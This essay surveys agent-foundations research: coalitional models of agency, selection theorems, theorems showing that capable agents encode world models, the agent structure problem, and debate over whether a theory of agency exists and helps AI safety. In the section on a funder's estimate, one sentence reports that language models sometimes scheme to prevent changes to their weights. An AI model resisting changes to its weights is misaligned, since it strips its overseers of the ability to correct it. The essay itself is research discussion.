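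They apply the theory to the Waluigi effect, the conjecture that encouraging a language model to play a benevolent character also strengthens a hostile opposite. Within their framework, drawing out the hostile character and then suppressing it reduces misalignment more than only reinforcing the benevolent one. But their subagents can't bid, lie or leave, so the theory omits the strategic behaviour that was Ngo's main reason for adding coalitions to active inference.

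### Would a coalition stay together?

Wyeth heard Ngo argue for coalitional agency at the 2025 conference at Carnegie Mellon and wrote a reply. He pointed out that some capable programs, such as a chess engine that searches a tree of moves with a fixed scoring rule, have no subagents. He also thinks a successful coalition stops looking like one. For example, a Portuguese man o' war is a colony of small, specialised organisms that work together so closely that people mistake it for a single jellyfish. Wyeth expects strong optimisation to turn most subagents into parts of a machine with one purpose.

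He also argued that coalitions which bargain in Garrabrant's way are unstable, because the members might choose a leader at random. The leader would then maximise its own expected utility, which would end the coalition.

Ngo answered that choosing a leader at random is usually a very wasteful bargain. He accepted that coalitions can collapse, as democracies sometimes become dictatorships, but said that countries where this happens tend to fall behind those where it doesn't. He also agreed that coalitional agents and agents like AIXI would behave alike in the limit of perfect planning. He thinks an agent short of that limit needs parts that can object to a clever plan even when they can't follow its reasoning, and he expects this to apply to AI systems well beyond human ability.

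Whether a random leader is wasteful depends on the compromises available. When Ann and Ben each value the museum at 0.4, a random leader gives them 0.5 each, and they can't both do better. When they each value it at 0.6, a random leader leaves each of them 0.1 worse off than the museum would. But they could then merge into a single agent that maximises the sum of their utilities and so chooses the museum. Ngo's answer therefore works against a random leader but not against a well-negotiated merger, which is where Wentworth and Lorell think committees end up. Against a merger, he has to rely on his other argument, that members can't check each other's utilities or be sure everyone will keep the deal. That seems plausible for people and companies, but less obvious for the parts of one AI system, which a training process could adjust together and which may have no way to leave.

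Wyeth later became less confident that Bayesian reasoning is a complete theory of intelligence, but he still wasn't convinced that coalitions were the right direction. Ngo agreed that his proposal needs much more mathematics and suggested working out which structures subagents would settle on if they bargained over how to organise themselves.

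## Deriving an agent's structure from its success

Ngo and Wyeth disagree about whether strong optimisation would leave coalitions inside an agent or turn them into a machine with one purpose. Axioms of rationality don't settle this, because each side can reject the other's axioms. A different approach is to work out what must be inside a system that does well across many environments, without assuming that the system is rational. Wentworth's *Selection Theorems* (2021) proposed a research programme for doing this. A selection theorem is a result about which kinds of agent will emerge in some broad class of environments when natural selection, machine-learning training or competition for profit favours success.

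### Type signatures

Wentworth wants these theorems to reveal an agent's type signature. Programmers use the term for the kinds of data a function takes in and returns. For an agent, Wentworth divides it into three questions: what the main components are, what they pass to each other and to the world, and how they correspond to the matter the agent is made of. In the expected-utility framework, the components are a probability distribution and a utility function. Observations go in and change the distribution, and actions come out. The framework barely addresses the third question, since it requires only that the agent behave as if it had these components. A full answer for *E. coli* would have to identify the molecules that store its memory of recent nutrient levels.

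Wentworth counts coherence arguments as early selection theorems. If avoiding sure losses helps animals survive or firms stay in business, selection should favour expected-utility maximisers. He thinks this is the right form of argument with the wrong assumptions. The theorems assume a list of bets whose outcomes the environment defines in advance, and an agent with no internal state that affects its preferences, whereas people and financial markets do have such a state. Wentworth suggests looking for better theorems by starting from facts about real agents. For example, animals that spend their lives fixed in one place don't usually develop brains, and a theorem might explain when a brain is worth having.

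DragonGod, a reader who reviewed the proposal, compared it to a result about sorting. Any method that sorts $n$ items by comparing them in pairs needs at least about $n \log n$ comparisons in the worst case. The proof covers every such method, including those not yet invented, and DragonGod hoped for equally general guarantees about AI systems. But DragonGod doubted that "agent" was the right category. A base language model, trained only to predict text, has no obvious goal. We could also call a pocket calculator an agent, but this wouldn't help us predict what it does. DragonGod would rather have theorems about whatever an optimisation process produces, agent or not. Developers have since trained language models to carry out long tasks, so their behaviour now fits the word "agent" better, but this doesn't show what is inside them.

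### How much a controller has to see

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem. As Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models*, the theorem shows that, under several strong assumptions, a controller that makes its surroundings as predictable as possible responds deterministically. A controller that does the same thing whatever happens can meet that condition, so the theorem does not prove that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it, although people often cite it as proof of this.

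Touchette and Lloyd (2000) proved a more informative result in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*. They measure control by how much it reduces entropy, which is uncertainty in bits. Suppose a lamp is equally likely to be on or off, so its entropy is 1 bit, and a controller can either press a switch that reverses it or leave it alone. A blind controller, which can't see the lamp, can't reduce the entropy, because the lamp remains equally likely to be on or off whether the controller always presses, never presses or tosses a coin to decide. A controller that looks first can press the switch only when the lamp is on, so the lamp always ends up off and the entropy falls to zero.

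If there were a separate "off" button, a blind controller could do this too. So we can't infer that a controller has looked just because it succeeded. It has to do better than any blind controller could. Let $X$ be the initial state, $X'$ the final state and $C$ the controller's action. Touchette and Lloyd's theorem is

$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}} \le \Delta H_{\text{open}} + I(X;C)$$

The left side is the entropy removed by a controller that can observe the system. $\Delta H_{\text{open}}$ is the most that any blind controller could remove from any starting distribution, and $I(X;C)$ is the mutual information between the initial state and the action. Each bit of entropy removed beyond $\Delta H_{\text{open}}$ therefore requires at least one bit of information about the system.

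The proof is short. Take all the occasions on which the controller chooses some particular action $c$. On those occasions the initial state has its own distribution, and the controller does exactly what a blind controller that always chose $c$ would do. It therefore can't remove more than $\Delta H_{\text{open}}$. Averaging over the actions gives

$$H(X \mid C) - H(X' \mid C) \le \Delta H_{\text{open}}$$

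Knowing the action can't increase entropy on average, so $H(X')$ is at least $H(X' \mid C)$. It follows that

$$H(X) - H(X') \le H(X) - H(X \mid C) + \Delta H_{\text{open}}$$

and $H(X) - H(X \mid C)$ is the mutual information.

*Proof Explained*, a tutorial on the theorem, applies it to a guessing game. A computer picks five binary digits at random and a player enters five digits. If the two strings match, the computer outputs 00000, and otherwise it outputs the string it picked. A player with no information about the string can remove at most 1 bit of entropy, so if a player reduces the entropy from 5 bits to 2.83, we can infer that the player had at least 1.17 bits of information about the string. The player in this example saw the first four digits, which gave 4 bits of information, and always guessed that the last was 1, so the bound is correct but loose. If the computer picks only strings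 that end in 1, the bound rises to 3 bits, because the same player always wins and reduces the entropy from 4 bits to 0.

The theorem covers a single step and measures only information about the present state of the world. The lamp's controller also has to know that the switch reverses the lamp, which the theorem doesn't measure. *Proof Explained* lists a version that measures this kind of knowledge as future work.

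### Agents that survive a change in their environment

An agent might decide whether to take an umbrella by looking at a barometer. As long as nobody interferes with the needle, a low reading is a good sign of rain. If a child pushes the needle down, the reading no longer predicts rain. An agent that decides well in both situations must in some way distinguish a sign of rain from a cause of it.

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a general version of this. Their agent chooses well under a large set of shifts, each of which changes how some variable in the environment behaves. They assume that we know the agent's utility function, that its choice doesn't affect the other variables its utility depends on, and that the best policy isn't the same under every shift. In almost all such decision problems, if the agent is optimal, its choices determine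 a causal model of everything that influences its utility, including which variables cause which and with what probabilities. If the agent is only nearly optimal, its choices determine an approximate model.

The proof finds the points at which the agent changes its decision. In the first umbrella example, the agent took its umbrella once the chance of rain passed 30%. Suppose we tell it that someone will set the needle low and that, with probability $q$, someone will also seed the clouds and make it rain. If $p$ is the chance of natural rain once the needle is set, the overall chance is $q + (1-q)p$. We raise $q$ until the agent takes the umbrella. If it switches at $q = 0.125$, then $0.125 + 0.875p = 0.3$, so $p$ is 0.2. We repeat the test with the needle set high. If $p$ is again 0.2, moving the needle has no effect on the rain. Richens and Everitt use such mixtures of shifts to work out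 every probability in the model.

This assumption is strong. An agent that responds correctly to every intervention we can describe would almost have to have causal knowledge, so one could object that the theorem assumes most of what it proves. Richens and colleagues later raised a similar worry about experiments on neural networks, in which researchers sometimes treat sensible behaviour under interventions as evidence of a world model. The agent in the theorem also adapts to each shift, whereas a deployed system might not detect the shift.

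### Reading a model out of a policy

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens and colleagues vary the agent's goals and keep the environment the same. The environment has finitely many states, its rules never change, and the agent can see the current state and eventually get from any state to any other. The agent receives each goal as an instruction, such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher". A goal's depth is the number of steps the agent must complete in sequence. For every goal of depth at most $n$, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues assume nothing else about how the agent works or how it was trained.

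Suppose a robot can press a button that brings a lift with some unknown probability $P$. We give it the goal of pressing the button 100 times and having the lift come either at most $r$ times or more than $r$ times. Its first action commits it to trying for one or the other. If $P$ is 0.3, a good robot will choose "more than" when $r$ is 10 and "at most" when $r$ is 50. An optimal robot will switch when $r$ reaches about 30, the median number of successes. We can therefore estimate $P$ by finding the value of $r$ at which the robot's first action changes and dividing it by 100. This requires only the robot's choice of first action for each $r$, so it never has to press the button. Repeating this for every state, action and possible next state gives a complete model of the environment.

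A robot that isn't optimal may switch at the wrong place, but it can't be far wrong without failing too often. Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate $\hat{P}$ satisfies

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P = 0.3$ and goals of depth 101, the error is at most 0.065 for an optimal agent and 0.092 for an agent that succeeds half as often. With goals of depth 10,001, the second agent's limit falls to 0.009. So even an agent that often fails must carry accurate information about its environment if it can handle deep enough goals. The bound is much weaker relative to $P$ for rare events. When $P$ is 0.001 and the goals have a depth of 101, it allows an optimal agent an error of about 0.0045, more than four times $P$.

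Agents that care only about the next step are an exception. Such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to work, so its choices can be optimal for every one-step goal and still reveal nothing useful about the probabilities.

Richens and colleagues tested the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, and agents trained on longer records could handle deeper goals. Every agent violated the theorem's main assumption by failing completely at some achievable goals. The method still recovered the environment with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, as in the theorem. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on uniformly good performance, though the environment was tiny.

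Most of the information about the environment comes from the agent having many goals. *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers* (2026) studies how much we can learn from an agent that is optimal for a single reward function. Suppose again that there are 20 states and 5 actions. Suppose also that the reward depends on the state and that we initially consider all possible transition probabilities equally likely. By symmetry, each of the $5^{20}$ policies that assign one action to every state is equally likely to be the best. Learning the best policy therefore gives us $20 \log_2 5$, or about 46 bits, whereas a full model of the environment consists of 1,900 separate probabilities.

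Several papers have since weakened the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that can't see everything or that act partly at random, and shows that less general agents also contain enough information to recover a model. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only that an agent do well on average over a set of tests. Nayebi treats each test as a bet. If the right choice has an 80% chance of success and the wrong one 20%, an agent that chooses wrongly a tenth of the time does 7.5% worse than the best possible result. An agent with a small average shortfall therefore can't often be wrong about bets with a clear answer.

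Nayebi also shows that a successful agent must remember the differences its tests depend on. If two corridors look the same but one leads to a lift and the other to a staircase, a robot that can reliably predict what lies ahead must remember how it got there, so its memory must be in different states in the two corridors. If no test depends on the difference, the memory need not record it. If we also assume that agents keep no unnecessary distinctions, any two agents whose shortfall vanishes must divide up their experience in the same way. This gives some support to Wentworth's idea that different minds will converge on the same concepts, at least if they face the same tests.

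Even a perfect agent doesn't have to know everything about its environment. Suppose it knows that each of two medicines cures half of patients. This is enough to choose treatments, but it doesn't determine whether a patient cured by the first medicine would also have been cured by the second. Nayebi shows that the recovered model leaves such questions open. Richens and colleagues add that an agent can achieve every goal in its environment without knowing which of two simultaneous changes caused the other. It does need to know this to cope with shifts in the environment, so adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

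### Structure, or a very large table

Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy *encodes* a world model, but they note that the agent may not use it for planning. In the lift example, we calculated the probability from the robot's answers. A robot that looked up the correct first action for each goal in a huge table would have given the same answers, so the theorem applies to it too, although nothing in the table looks like a model of a lift.

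Garrabrant asked in 2019 whether agent-like behaviour implies an agent-like architecture, and Wentworth later offered a bounty for progress on the question. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (Altair, 2024) describes an architecture with a world model that improves with experience, a planner that proposes actions and uses the model to predict their results, and a representation of values that ranks those results. This is broader than expected-utility maximisation, because the parts can be crude. The agent structure problem is to find conditions under which everything that performs well is built roughly like this, though Altair would be equally excited by a disproof.

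The environments have to be varied, because a system can succeed in one kind of environment without a map or plan. For example, a robot that keeps its left hand on the wall always gets out of a maze without loops. Lookup tables are harder to exclude, because a table can copy whatever an agent does over a fixed period. Altair mainly suggests limiting the length of the program, since a table needs a row for every sequence of observations, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with time. He hopes for a theorem that gives the minimum amount of agent structure a system must have, based on its length, how long it ran and how well it did. He hasn't defined "amount of agent structure", and *Agent structure problem*, a short page on the topic, calls the idea a "pre-formal conjecture".

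Harwood (2025), in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, worked out the argument about length. Suppose a table has $K$ entries in total, counting both inputs and outputs, and the $i$-th distinct entry appears $k_i$ times. Even with the best possible compression, the table takes up at least

$$\sum_i k_i \log_2 \frac{K}{k_i}$$

bits. Now suppose a black box contains a program of 10,000 bits, and we test it on 502 inputs that all differ from each other and from the outputs, which are also all different. The table would have 1,004 distinct entries and take at least 10,011 bits. If the box answers every test correctly, it can't be using a table of that kind.

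This excludes very little. In the comments, one reader pointed out that a program might do a simple calculation and then look up the result in a small table. Harwood replied that such a program has captured something real about the function, so he wouldn't call it just a lookup table. Another reader thought that nearly all real programs mix calculation with lookup, and that what matters for prediction is which calculation they use. We also need to know the program's length, and a large neural network has room for a large table. But Harwood explains convincingly why the distinction matters: a table and a calculation may agree on every test and then differ on the first input that the table doesn't cover. People still debate how far this applies to trained systems. A March 2026 post in LessWrong's *Agent-Structure Problem* list describes language models as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits.

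*Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* (2026) rules out lookup tables by using ever larger tests. For example, suppose a delivery robot works in a series of separate cities, the $n$-th of which is a grid of $n$ by $n$ junctions, and may have to go from any junction to any other. In the tenth city, a robot that always drives north succeeds in only 450 of the 9,900 possible journeys, and its share of successes shrinks towards zero as the cities grow. A finite table can list the right turns for some journeys, but it needs a default action for the rest. In large enough cities, nearly all journeys are missing from the table, so the robot does hardly better than one that always takes the default action. A robot that keeps succeeding on at least a fixed, nonzero share of journeys, however large the cities get, therefore can't be using a finite table.

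The post then assumes that the policy is a finite automaton, a machine that reads its input one symbol at a time and moves between finitely many internal states, each with an action attached. If the policy gave only one action for infinitely many inputs, it would be a table with a default. A policy that beats the tables must therefore have at least two actions that it gives for infinitely many inputs each. Because the machine has finitely many states, it must revisit some of them when it reads long enough inputs, so it contains either at least two loops or one loop that passes through states with different actions. These loops let the policy treat infinitely many inputs alike based on a pattern those inputs share.

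This does deduce structure from success, but the structure is only a loop, which is much simpler than a planner. In the grid cities, a robot can reach every destination by going north or south until it is level with the destination, then going east or west, without comparing plans or predicting their results. All rules of this kind might fail in harder environments, and the post suggests adding assumptions about the environment until success requires something like a world model or a search. Nobody has yet found assumptions that do this.

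### What the theorems show about goals

These results are mostly about agents' world models, not their goals. Richens and colleagues give the agent its goal as an input, so their theorem doesn't address what the agent would do without one. Richens and Everitt assume that we know the utility function. Touchette and Lloyd require only a reduction in entropy, so a controller that always leaves a lamp on counts as equal to one that always leaves it off.

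Richens and colleagues describe their method as completing a set of three. Planning finds a policy from a world model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the goal from a policy and a world model, and their method infers the world model from a policy and a goal. But for a trained AI system we may have only the policy. Suppose the robot in the lift example has the goal of keeping lifts busy, whatever goal we give it. It might choose "more than $r$" every time, and we would conclude that the lift always comes. The theorem doesn't cover this robot, because the robot fails at many of the goals we set, but we couldn't discover those failures without testing the lift ourselves.

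The Kelly rule, which Wentworth includes among the selection theorems, comes closer to a result about what agents maximise. With the biased coin from the earlier example, someone who always bets 20% of their money, as the Kelly rule recommends, will grow it by about 2% per toss in the long run, while someone who always bets half will lose about 3% per toss. Competition for wealth therefore favours people who bet as if they were maximising the expected logarithm of their money, whatever they want the money for.

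A solution to Altair's problem would go further by showing that a successful system contains some representation of values, though it might not show which values. Altair notes that a policy may score well by one utility function while trying to increase another that is similar enough. For example, a delivery robot whose goal is to reach customers and one whose goal is to ring doorbells could both have perfect records in every test. To tell them apart from their success alone, we would have to think in advance of an environment in which the two goals conflict.

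This is a problem for Wentworth's main intended use of selection theorems, which was to find out what kind of thing human values are. In the discussion of his proposal, he argued that attempts to learn values from behaviour fail for lack of good assumptions, and that a theory of what evolution selects for could supply them. The theorems so far could justify assuming that people have models of their surroundings, but they are much less helpful for values, since evolution selected for surviving descendants and people came to care about many other things.

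## Whether such a theory exists, and whether AI safety needs it

After more than a decade of work, researchers have good partial theories of belief, several competing theories of goals, and theorems that reveal more about an agent's model of the world than about its goals. A general theory of agents may be hard to find, or it may not exist. Whether AI safety needs such a theory is a separate question. Even if one exists, researchers might find it too late to help, or developers might make AI systems safe without it.

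### Several models or one theory

People in agent foundations often say that "we are confused about agency", usually as a reason to delay advanced AI until someone has done the mathematics. Wyeth (2026) objected to the slogan in *We are confused about agency*, although he works in the field. He took confusion to mean lacking even the right concepts, and he thought statistics, economics, game theory and learning theory already supply most of those we need. He was about 65% confident that the slogan is simply wrong. He compared agency to life. Evolution explains a lot about all living things, and thermodynamics limits what any of them can do, but they survive by many different mechanisms.

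Ngo replied that Wyeth had misread the slogan. He thinks we do have an established theory, expected utility maximisation, and that its anomalies suggest a much better one remains to be found. He wants researchers to concentrate on the clearest anomalies, whether or not these look relevant to safety. Before Einstein, he said, someone could have wrongly argued that physicists weren't confused about space and time, because many of their equations already used both to make accurate predictions.

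Wyeth answered that expected utility works quite well for ideal agents and that he doesn't expect a very clean theory for limited ones. He suggested that people might use different models for different aspects of agency, with some general principles and connections between them, and might never finish. Ngo accepted that his advice assumed a clean theory of limited agents exists, and said he hadn't realised this was their main disagreement.

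The two views suggest different research. Someone who agrees with Ngo will treat the five-and-ten problem, the Löbian obstacle and the failure of realizability as possible clues to a single missing idea. Someone who agrees with Wyeth can instead use logical induction for mathematical uncertainty and infra-Bayesianism for worlds too big to model, with little need to combine them.

### A clean theory in the limit

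Another commenter offered a reason to expect a clean theory. As an agent's limits disappear, a correct theory of limited agents should turn into the theory of unlimited ones, just as relativity turns into Newton's mechanics at low speeds. Wyeth replied that this only describes what a clean theory would have to be like if one existed.

He is right about the logic. Gases, for example, all obey the same simple law relating pressure, volume and temperature when the pressure is low enough. At higher pressures each gas departs from that law in its own way, so engineers use different corrections for steam and for carbon dioxide. Their formulas all reduce to the simple law at low pressure, but that doesn't mean one simple formula covers every gas at every pressure. Similarly, the best chess programs for one second, ten seconds and a minute per move could each rely on different tricks, even if they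 approach perfect play as the time increases.

The example only partly supports Wyeth, though. Statistical mechanics is a general theory that explains how the corrections arise from the forces between molecules, but anyone using it has to supply the details of the particular gas. Similarly, a theory of agents could apply the same principles to a bacterium and a company, but we would need many facts about each to predict what it would do.

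Another reason for doubt is that algorithms tend to get more complicated as they get better. The school method for multiplying two 1,024-by-1,024 matrices needs about 1.07 billion multiplications of numbers. Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs about 282 million but is harder to understand, and the methods that are fastest in theory are far more complicated still. If reasoning is like this, the most capable agents will be the hardest to describe. However, a theory could describe the process that finds good algorithms instead of the algorithms themselves. For example, the procedure for training a neural network fits on a page, even though the trained network may contain billions of numbers.

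### Relativity, biology and computability

Wyeth found Ngo's analogy with Einstein weak, because Einstein had a specific problem to solve. He had to account for the fact that observers moving at different steady speeds all measure the same speed of light. The commenter who had argued from limits replied that Einstein's thought experiments about synchronising clocks closely resemble a philosopher's reasoning about time from first principles.

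Astronomers' experience suggests that an anomaly is weak evidence for a new theory. In the 1840s Uranus was not quite where Newton's theory predicted, because an undiscovered planet, Neptune, was pulling on it. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from the prediction, so astronomers searched for another planet, but this time Newton's theory was wrong, and general relativity explained the difference. Any new theory had to match the exact size of that difference. The five-and-ten problem is a looser test, because it requires only that the agent take the ten, and very different theories can meet that requirement.

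Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, challenged Wyeth's analogy with life by pointing out that biologists before Darwin also had a large literature and shared concepts. After Linnaeus classified the species, a biologist might have thought the confusion was over because she couldn't imagine what later biologists would add. Wyeth wondered whether he would have made a similar mistake about Lamarck's theory of adaptation, but he suspects our understanding of agency is more formal and more unified than biology was in 1800.

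Biology fits both views, since a single theory explains why organisms are adapted to their surroundings and thousands of mechanisms explain how. Wyeth thinks one person could put together an account that explains agency about as well as evolution and genetics explain biology, or a little worse. Benson-Tilsen called this "kind of a low bar" and thinks alignment needs much more, but he agrees that no theory will remove all the complexity. He compares a mind to a laptop's operating system, which needs special code for the keyboard, the screen and the wifi but is still much easier to understand than a large mass of unstructured machine code. The two disagree more about how much a theory has to explain than about whether one exists.

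Altair prefers the analogy with the theory of computation, which Alan Turing worked out without experiments. One commenter pointed out that Turing wrote his 1936 paper to solve a problem in pure mathematics, rather than to help people build better computers, as Altair had suggested. An anonymous critic made the more serious objection that computation may be a rare exception, because people have tried to formalise many ideas that seem just as clear and have mostly failed.

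Mathematicians trust the definition of computation partly because Turing and Alonzo Church started from very different definitions that turned out to cover exactly the same functions. Theories of agents haven't converged in this way. An infra-Bayesian agent sometimes prefers a lottery to every one of its prizes, which an expected-utility maximiser never does. A group that multiplies its members' utilities sometimes does too, but for a different reason. If researchers with different starting points arrived at the same theory, that would be better evidence that a general theory exists than any of these analogies.

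### Momentum or fitness

Ngo used to be on the other side of this argument. According to the wiki page *Something like realism about rationality*, he introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018 for the view that intelligence is more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum with an exact equation and prove things about it. Fitness is also a useful concept, but it depends on almost everything about an animal and its surroundings, so no biologist can write a simple equation for it in terms of the animal's basic traits. At the time, Ngo expected intelligence to be more like fitness, partly because it is so messy in people, animals and neural networks.

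One critic replied that fitness has a simple definition, the expected number of descendants, and that biologists routinely study evolution with mathematical models. The critic argued that the general theory needn't be as complicated as any particular species, just as a theory of planets is simpler than a full description of the Earth. Another pointed out that astronomers who wrongly thought planets moved in circles still made progress because they were looking for a rule. Ngo answered that planets are unusually easy to formalise, and that someone studying what makes people happy or start-ups succeed may learn more from experiments than from elegant equations.

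Some people thought the dispute didn't matter. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) quotes Demski, who doesn't believe there is a "true rationality out there in the world" either. He works on agent foundations because he is still confused about what we mean by words like "rationality" and "agency", and because AI safety seems fairly hopeless to him while that confusion lasts. One reviewer of Ngo's original post, who had argued about it at length with Demski and the alignment researcher Rohin Shah, concluded that they had disagreed partly because they meant different things by "realism".

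Ngo has since written, in a comment under Altair's essay, that he now holds something very close to the view he had criticised, and that we should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics.

### Four ways a theory might help

A theory could be correct and still not help with safety. During the debate about realism, one sceptic suggested that a general theory of evolution yields conclusions such as "species evolve faster when there are predators", which won't help anyone build a better bird. An equally general theory of agents might imply that agents achieve less when other agents oppose them.

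Rice and Manheim distinguish four arguments for research on "highly reliable agent designs", the name MIRI's researchers gave their work on the theory of ideal agents.

| Argument | What the research has to do | Main objections |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Produce some useful results, such as warnings about flawed decision procedures | It may also help people build more capable AI |
| Deconfusion | Make researchers less confused about minds and agency, with or without a precise theory | Other research does this too, and imprecise ideas may not be enough |
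| Precise specification | Let developers build at least one advanced AI system that they understand | A precise theory may not exist, or may be too costly to apply |
| Prediction | Let researchers predict roughly what any advanced AI system will do, however people built it | The same, and it asks for much more |

Rice and Manheim use logical symbols to show how far apart precise specification and prediction are. Let $P(x)$ mean that we can understand and predict the behaviour of AI system $x$ well enough. Precise specification needs a theory that makes the first of these statements true, and prediction needs one that makes the second true:

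$$\exists x\,P(x) \qquad\qquad \forall x\,P(x)$$

An engineer may know how to build one kind of bridge that won't fall down, even if they can't tell whether every bridge in the world is safe. Wyeth made the same point about software, saying that we can write programs we can verify even though we can't verify arbitrary programs.

This distinction matters more now than it did in 2022, because developers have built very capable systems by training neural networks whose reasoning they don't fully understand. A theory that lets someone build a different kind of system from scratch will help only if developers are willing to switch to that system. To understand the systems we have, we need a theory that comes closer to prediction, though it only has to cover the kinds of network people actually train. Wentworth wants a predictive theory, which he compares to statistical mechanics. Statistical mechanics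 adds nothing in principle to quantum mechanics, but in practice we could predict very little about a gas without it.

Shah doubts that MIRI's theories will ever be precise enough. Rice and Manheim call a theory precise if people can build at least two more levels of theory or design on it. Economists, for instance, have tried to build a theory of markets on a theory of individual preferences, and a theory of inflation on top of that. For AI, a theory of ideal agents might have to support a theory of practical approximations, which would have to support a design. If the first theory is only roughly right, the design may not inherit any of its guarantees.

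The argument from incidental utility is the easiest to defend, because the other three also claim that this is the most important kind of alignment research and that alignment is impossible without it. Those claims can be true only if research on machine-learning safety is unlikely to succeed by itself. But even the modest argument has a drawback, according to Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory. He has argued that decision theory helps us understand how AI systems could fail, but also that researching it might speed up AI development, which he gave as a reason for stopping his own research.

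### A funder's estimate

In *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, Dewey (2017) doubted that this research would significantly help researchers to build aligned AI systems. He led work on technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy, which had given MIRI a grant. He estimated the chance at about 20% if the research reached a high level of maturity and people did little other work on alignment. Allowing for the other work that people would actually do, he lowered this to about 10%.

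Dewey had found no case where a complete set of axioms for an AI system had helped anyone design the system or fix a problem with it. The research also had few supporters among AI researchers. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review five of the papers. Based on their reviews and those of its own advisers, it concluded that the work had little potential to reduce risk compared with other technical research. Dewey knew that such evidence could mislead, since he thought MIRI's decision theory was good philosophy although most academic philosophers had ignored it. But he thought it was more promising to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of.

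Soares replied that AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas that AI researchers were already using. He thought the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes gave a better picture of what basic theory can do. He also compared early mistakes in AI design to a small decision in the 1970s about how the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, which still causes security flaws. But he didn't think most flaws would lead to catastrophe, because a system with a serious flaw would most likely just not work.

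Dewey thought the theory was least likely to apply if advanced AI came soon and resembled the machine learning of the time. That is roughly what happened, and developers now train their systems on human demonstrations and feedback. This training hasn't settled whether AI safety needs the theory, since language models trained this way sometimes scheme to prevent changes to their weights. Dewey had expected that if a lack of theory caused serious problems, some would appear early enough for researchers to notice. Problems have appeared, but it isn't clear that a theory of agents would have prevented them.

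Dewey still wanted some of this research to go ahead, because he thought 10% was high enough to justify some funding and few other funders were likely to provide it.

Wyeth would rather study particular problems than agency in general. One such problem is what it means for one system to reliably let another correct it. He thinks it is a mistake to study what a mind fundamentally is when the goal is to understand trust. Benson-Tilsen answered that a mind that can change itself might discard the part researchers had understood, so they need to know which parts will last. This is a good reason to want a general theory of agents that rewrite themselves. The argument is weaker for a system that changes only when its developers retrain it, because they can test it again each time.

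### Theories that nobody can test

Showell compared agent foundations to string theory because of what it studies. String theorists study energies far too high for any experiment, and he thinks agent foundations similarly reasons about idealised superintelligent systems, using people and existing AI systems mainly as examples to fit the theory to. Altair replied that he doesn't work this way, and that most of Garrabrant's, Demski's, Ngo's and Wentworth's work doesn't either.

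Altair thinks his problem is the reverse of most scientific problems. Scientists usually observe a phenomenon and look for the laws behind it. With AI, we already know the laws, such as the mathematics of computation and the learning algorithms, and want to know what they will lead to. He points out that cosmologists learned a great deal about the origin of the universe without experimenting on it, and that nuclear physicists got the first detonations mostly right on the first try. But cosmologists had observations from telescopes, and the physicists had measured how uranium and plutonium behave before they built a bomb. The anonymous critic wanted similar evidence from people and current AI systems. If a theory has no implications for either, it is hard to see why we should trust its predictions about the first superintelligence.

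IanWS (2026), in *Agent Foundations Reminds Me of Continental Philosophy*, complains that much of the field builds abstractions on other abstractions. One example is Andrew Critch's work on boundaries, which starts with an employee trying to keep work separate from the rest of life. Critch later formalises boundaries using Markov blankets, which are sets of variables that carry all the influence between the inside of a system and the outside. IanWS likes the original idea but worries that the mathematics makes it seem more precise than it is, and compares the formalism to the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan's algebraic formulas about the self.

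The essay criticises the field both for too little rigour and for too much formality. A reader objected to this combination, but both criticisms can be right, because a proof can be rigorous even when nobody has shown that its symbols correspond to anything real.

Another reader ended a lecture in Tokyo by asking why people weren't applying these theories to language models, for example to find out whether ChatGPT uses functional decision theory or Gemini is an infra-Bayesian reasoner. In most of the papers this reader had seen, researchers just asked the models what they would do in some puzzle. A defender of the field replied that nobody can experiment on a superintelligence that doesn't exist. AI systems may also invent new kinds of AI to which the lessons from today's models don't apply.

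That reply doesn't apply to theories that already have testable consequences. For example, an infra-Bayesian agent's choices between a sure payment and each of two opposite tickets may not fit any single prior. An experimenter could give an AI agent choices like these during a real task, with a payoff it needed, such as computing time. The result could show that one of the theories doesn't describe the agent's behaviour, though it wouldn't reveal how the agent reasons. Wyeth's successful prediction about language models and Solomonoff's distribution was a test of this type. He also points to work by Peter Bloem in which first training a model on similar artificial data improved its predictions of ordinary text.

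### When proofs become cheap

AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. This should help agent foundations most where researchers already know what they want to prove. AI systems could relieve the shortage of researchers on Kosoy's agenda, for example by looking for matching upper and lower regret bounds or for infra-Bayesian algorithms that run fast enough to use. Altair would benefit less, because much of his work comes before there is a theorem to prove. He says that even more of this early work is discarded than of finished theorems.

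In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) distinguishes running experiments from conceptual research, which includes working out what alignment should aim for and how to measure it. He expects conceptual research to be harder to automate because it has no verifiable signal of progress. For example, a proof checker can confirm a theorem about optimisers without showing that its definition of "optimiser" is a good one.

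Choosing definitions is therefore likely to become the main bottleneck, though fast automated proving will help with that too. If a researcher had twenty possible definitions of an optimiser, an AI system could try to prove that each one includes a simple model of a bacterium and excludes a bottle cap, then search for strange objects that satisfy it. Most of the definitions might fail within a day. With a fast prover, Garrabrant and colleagues could have compared many definitions against their list of 17 desirable properties before settling on logical induction.

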